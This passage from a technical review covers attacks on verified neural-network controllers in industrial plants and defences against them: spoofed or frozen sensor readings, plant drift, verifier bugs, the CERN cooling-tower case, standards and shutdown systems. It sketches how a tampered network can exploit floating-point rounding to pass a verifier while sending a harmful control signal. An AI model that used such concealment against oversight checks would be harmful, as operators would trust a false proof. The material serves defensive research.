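A physics check doesn't catch this attack either. With a reading of zero and no action, the plant's equation predicts another reading of zero, which matches what the frozen sensor reports. A sensor frozen at 0.05 is easier to catch. The controller responds with u = −0.03 at every step, which drives a plant that starts at zero past −0.2 in six steps. But each time, the equation predicts a next reading of 0.025 and the sensor still reports 0.05, so a run-time check can raise an alarm if the normal noise is smaller than the 0.025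 mismatch.

A cruder attack works faster, because setting the reading to 1 makes the controller apply −0.6, which takes the plant from zero to −0.6 in one step. A range check could reject that reading, since attacks within the bound never push the reading above 0.22. The controller would then need another input, such as a second sensor, or a safe way to stop.

A certificate also applies to only one set of network weights. If an intruder changes a weight on the controller, the proof no longer covers the running network. The operator can detect the change by comparing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file) of the installed weights with the hash of the verified weights, unless the intruder also controls the program that makes the comparison.

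### A plant that has changed since the proof

An attacker who stays within the bound can still succeed if the real loop differs from the one in the proof. The table shows the limit on the scalar plant's deviation under false readings of up to 0.1, with one hypothetical change made to the loop at a time.

| Change since the proof | Limit on the deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| The controller rounds readings to the nearest 0.1 | 0.18 |
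| Readings arrive one step late | 0.26 |
| A worn valve delivers a quarter of the commanded action | 0.30 |
| Deviations grow by 40% per step without control, instead of 10% | 0.30 |

In the last three cases, the attacker can push the plant out of its safe range without exceeding the perturbation bound. Delay is worst for controllers that react strongly. A gain of 1.1 gave the smallest deviation in the original loop, but with a one-step delay the plant's oscillations grow by about 5% per step even without an attack.

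Some current tools leave out this kind of timing. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which the controllers read the plant at intervals and hold each action until the next reading. One of the four tools, immrax, can't represent this and treats the controller as if it reacted continuously, so its proofs cover a faster controller than the one in the benchmark.

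*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, warns that changes to production processes can also make learned models less accurate. It calls this model drift and lists reduced safety among the consequences.

Engineers can build many of these changes into the proof. They can let the valve's strength vary between 25% and 100%, or add the previous reading as a second state variable to represent the delay. Each addition leaves less margin for model and sensor errors. Someone also has to notice if the valve's strength falls below 25%, because the proof no longer applies there.

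### Rounding on the machine

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but controllers round their numbers. In single precision, a 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1. In 64-bit double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first.

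*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about its output on a real machine. For a network nobody has tampered with, the two outputs probably differ very little, and a small margin in the proof should cover the difference, but an attacker who supplies the network can make the difference as large as they like.

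A simplified example shows how. Let s be the result of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and let g(x) be a harmful control signal between 0 and 10. The attacker adds this term to the controller's output:

ReLU(g(x) − 10s)

In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the term is zero for every input, and a verifier correctly proves that it has no effect. But on a single-precision controller s is 0, and the full harmful signal reaches the valve.

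Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way, and misled every verifier they tested. The attacker must know the machine the network will run on and tamper with the network before anyone verifies it. The attack is therefore a form of corrupted model settings, a threat that most certificates leave out. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find false proofs by two verifiers.

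Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the controller still rounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as one solution, since its rounding errors have a known limit. Another is to verify the program that will actually run. This is slow, but it has been done for a small controller at CERN.

### Faulty verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. These are hard to find because, when a verifier reports "verified" and no attack succeeds, nobody knows whether the verdict is right. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with 26 small networks, trained to have a total of 206 known counterexamples that strong attack searches failed to find. Any verifier that reports one of these cases as verified must be wrong.

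Three of the four verifiers tested gave false verdicts. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with a layer that averages neighbouring values, because both relied on a software library that silently assumed a particular spacing between the averaged groups. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, gave false verdicts on two other kinds of network, for reasons that remain unknown.

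Comparing verifiers' results is a common way to check them, but agreement is weak evidence when two tools share code. With the averaging bug, for example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have given the same wrong answer. None of the verifiers made an error on the fully connected networks, a simple type that many neural controllers use.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the yearly verification contest now includes test cases of this kind. A stronger safeguard is a verifier that produces a proof that a separate program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that such proof checking exists only for a specific verifier.

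### The cooling tower at CERN

Cooling towers supply chilled water to CERN's Large Hadron Collider. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2023) analyses an early version of the neural controller for these towers. The network has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. It uses three temperatures to choose a fan speed and one of three modes: ventilation (spray the water and run the fan), showering (spray without the fan) or bypass.

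Lopez-Miguel and colleagues expressed each of six properties as a claim and searched for inputs that contradict it. For the first two, the claim was that a mode or fan speed can never occur, so they wanted to find a counterexample.

| Property | Counterexample? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Each mode can occur | Yes | As intended |
| Each range of fan speeds can occur | Yes | As intended |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% | Yes | The network breaks the rule |
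| In ventilation mode, higher temperatures don't change the mode | Yes | The network breaks the rule |
| The scores for the modes never overflow | No | The property holds |
| A slight change in the inputs doesn't change the mode | Yes | Shows where the modes meet |

The researchers entered a counterexample to the fan-speed rule into the manufacturer's PLC simulator, and the fault appeared there too. They had not expected a finished controller and planned to use such results to find a better network.

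The specialised verifier, nnenum, checked each property it could handle in less than a second. But it accepts only one output, so the researchers had to split the network in two and could not check the rule that links mode and fan speed. They also had to translate the network by hand into a format whose number types differ from the PLC's. CERN's own tool, PLCverif, worked directly on the PLC code and could express all six properties, but took 82 minutes on average to answer the question about a single mode.

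Plain testing worked surprisingly well. With temperatures in steps of 0.1 °C, the three inputs have only 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, and a computer tried them all in 288 seconds. Testing every combination is as good as a proof for those values, but it doesn't cover readings in between. It also doesn't scale to many more inputs, because 22 measurements with 100 values each would have 10⁴⁴ combinations.

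The case also shows how easily a formal requirement can go wrong. As printed, the formula for the fan-speed rule lacks the "NOT" that the other formulas have, so it requires the forbidden fan speeds instead of ruling them out. This may be a misprint, and the simulator confirmed that the fault was real. But a verifier checks whatever formula it is given. Fink and colleagues describe how a requirement passes from a safety engineer to a control engineer and then to a formal methods specialist, and warn that the three specialists' different technical languages often cause misunderstandings.

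The controller's main purpose is to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits, but none of the six properties covers this requirement. It is a closed-loop property, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left such properties for future work. Without that proof, they can say where a slightly false reading would switch the tower from one mode to another, but not whether the water would then become too warm.

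### How large a closed loop can be

Fink and colleagues report that the best verifiers can handle tens of thousands of neurons for a single pass through a network. Closed loops are much harder to verify. The 2026 competition had 12 benchmark systems, each with at most 12 state variables, and the proofs covered at most 40 seconds of operation.

Sasaki and colleagues list 23 test cases for CORA, one of the four tools. CORA proved the required property in 14, found a violation in seven and was inconclusive in two. For example, it took 33 seconds to verify 5 seconds of flight for a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables.

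The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA could not verify a spacecraft-docking problem with only four variables, because its bounds on the possible states grew out of control over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs looked stable. It verified a cart-pole, also with four variables, only after the researchers cut the range of each variable's starting value to 40% of its original width, which left about 2.6% of the original set of starting states.

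The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. One benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, which must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states.

The cart-pole proof covers forty seconds, but for a chemical plant the number of control steps matters more than the time. The proof's 500 steps would last more than eight hours in a plant that acts once a minute. A plant that runs for months still needs an invariant set. The invariant sets described earlier covered up to 56 state variables for a line of simple vehicles, but verification took 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables.

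The competition also provides little evidence about industrial attacks. Its benchmarks include vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robots and pendulums, but no process plants or power grids, and the controller receives the true state in all of them.

### Standards, guidance and law

IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, still has not been updated for neural networks. The full set of documents that IEC (2026) issued in February contains the 2016 main part and its 2017 amendment.

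More general rules are being drafted. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes the risks of AI in safety functions and methods for dealing with them. It is a technical report and sets no requirements, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will. Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect equipment run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Comments on a draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project entry.

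IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, is also under revision. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new part 1, had a planned publication date of September 2026. TR 5469 sorts AI software into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that are.
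- Class III: no known methods are sufficient.

According to BSI's page on the draft, it applies to class I software, and to class II software if developers also meet TS 22440. The page gives no equivalent condition for class III. A small neural controller with a verified invariant set might qualify for class II, but one too large for any verifier to handle would be less likely to.

The draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but leaves the security requirements to other standards. A network could therefore meet the safety standard even if no one has stated a perturbation bound.

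Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029, deals directly with the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, from 2023, explains how to assess robustness with formal methods. Fink and colleagues count it among the few standards that recommend such methods for high-risk systems.

Besides model drift, the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners warns that attackers can manipulate data and models to bypass safety measures, that false alarms can distract operators, and that a central store of sensor data helps attackers plan more precise attacks. The last risk applies to both defences, because the data used to train a physics-informed model or identify a plant's equations would also help an attacker construct consistent false readings.

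Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs where appropriate. The Act doesn't require a mathematical proof of robustness. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so the requirement may apply to a controller but not to the attack detector that protects it.

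The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start for this category to December 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to an operator depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Conventional protections

Plants have other ways to limit an attack, and most are simpler than a neural network with a proof. One is network separation, which keeps control equipment apart from office networks and the internet. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues point out in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning* that US guidance for industrial systems relies mainly on this separation, which they consider insufficient because some attacks start inside the separated network.

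Authentication protects readings on their way to the controller but, as with the grid meters, doesn't protect against a compromised sensor. Mertoguno and colleagues note that encryption doesn't help against a compromised controller either, because it protects the false commands as well. A physics check can help, since an authenticated reading may still contradict the others.

Redundant equipment protects very well against random failures. *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* (Fink and Fernández Adiego, 2023) illustrates this with a fault tree (a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components) for a CERN safety system. One shut-off path has a 3.3% chance of failing and the other 0.8%, but the chance that both fail is only about 0.1%. These figures don't apply if an attacker can disable both paths. Mertoguno and colleagues therefore recommend redundant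 components that differ from one another, so that one weakness doesn't affect them all. Redundant sensors have the same limit, since they can correct false readings only while enough of them remain uncompromised.

Mertoguno and colleagues also suggest allowing each operation only in the plant modes where it makes sense. For example, a controller would accept new software only in maintenance mode. For a neural controller, this would prevent an intruder from replacing the verified weights during normal operation unless the intruder could also change the mode.

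The most useful addition for attacks outside the perturbation bound is an independent shutdown system with its own sensor and its own means of stopping the process. It doesn't need to detect the attack or use any information about the neural network. Suppose one is set to act when the scalar plant passes 0.15. With the controller's sensor frozen at zero, a plant that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.161 after five steps, and the shutdown system has three more steps to stop it before it passes 0.2.

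But a shutdown is expensive, and it may be what the attacker wants. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues designed their attacks on the simulated chemical plant to force one. The certified controller's proved limit of 0.12 means that false readings within the bound can't push the plant to 0.15 and trigger a shutdown. The shutdown system then has to deal only with larger attacks.

Shutdown logic is also easier to verify than a neural network. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes how CERN checked the PLC program that keeps people out of radiation areas at the FAIR accelerator in Germany. The program has too many configurations to test them all. Formal verification found discrepancies between the program and its requirements, and the developers corrected them. Separate teams wrote the requirements, developed the program and verified it, which reduces the risk that one misunderstanding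 affects all three.

The shutdown system has to be independent. In 2017, the security company FireEye reported that attackers had used malware called Triton to reach an industrial plant's safety controllers and try to reprogram them. Some controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. The US advisory on Iranian-affiliated intruders also describes altered logic that disabled shutdown and alarm functions. If the shutdown function runs on a controller that the attacker can reprogram, or reads the same sensor as the neural network, the three spare steps in the example disappear.

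### Use in real plants

Machine learning is already common in industry. According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot early signs of failure, while language models are more common in business systems. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. CISA's list covers both established and potential uses, but it does not include physics-informed networks or certified neural controllers.

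Fink and Fernández Adiego report in their slides that CERN's cooling-tower network is not yet deployed. The slides are dated July 2023 but mention a paper accepted for a 2024 conference, so this was probably still true somewhat later. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues still describe applying the new AI safety standards to CERN's neural networks as future work.

Tests of physics-informed defences have come somewhat closer to real equipment. Homaei and colleagues tested their digital twin of a water plant on recordings from two working testbeds, and Suprabhath and colleagues ran their detector for small direct-current grids on real-time hardware. No operating plant depended on either defence.
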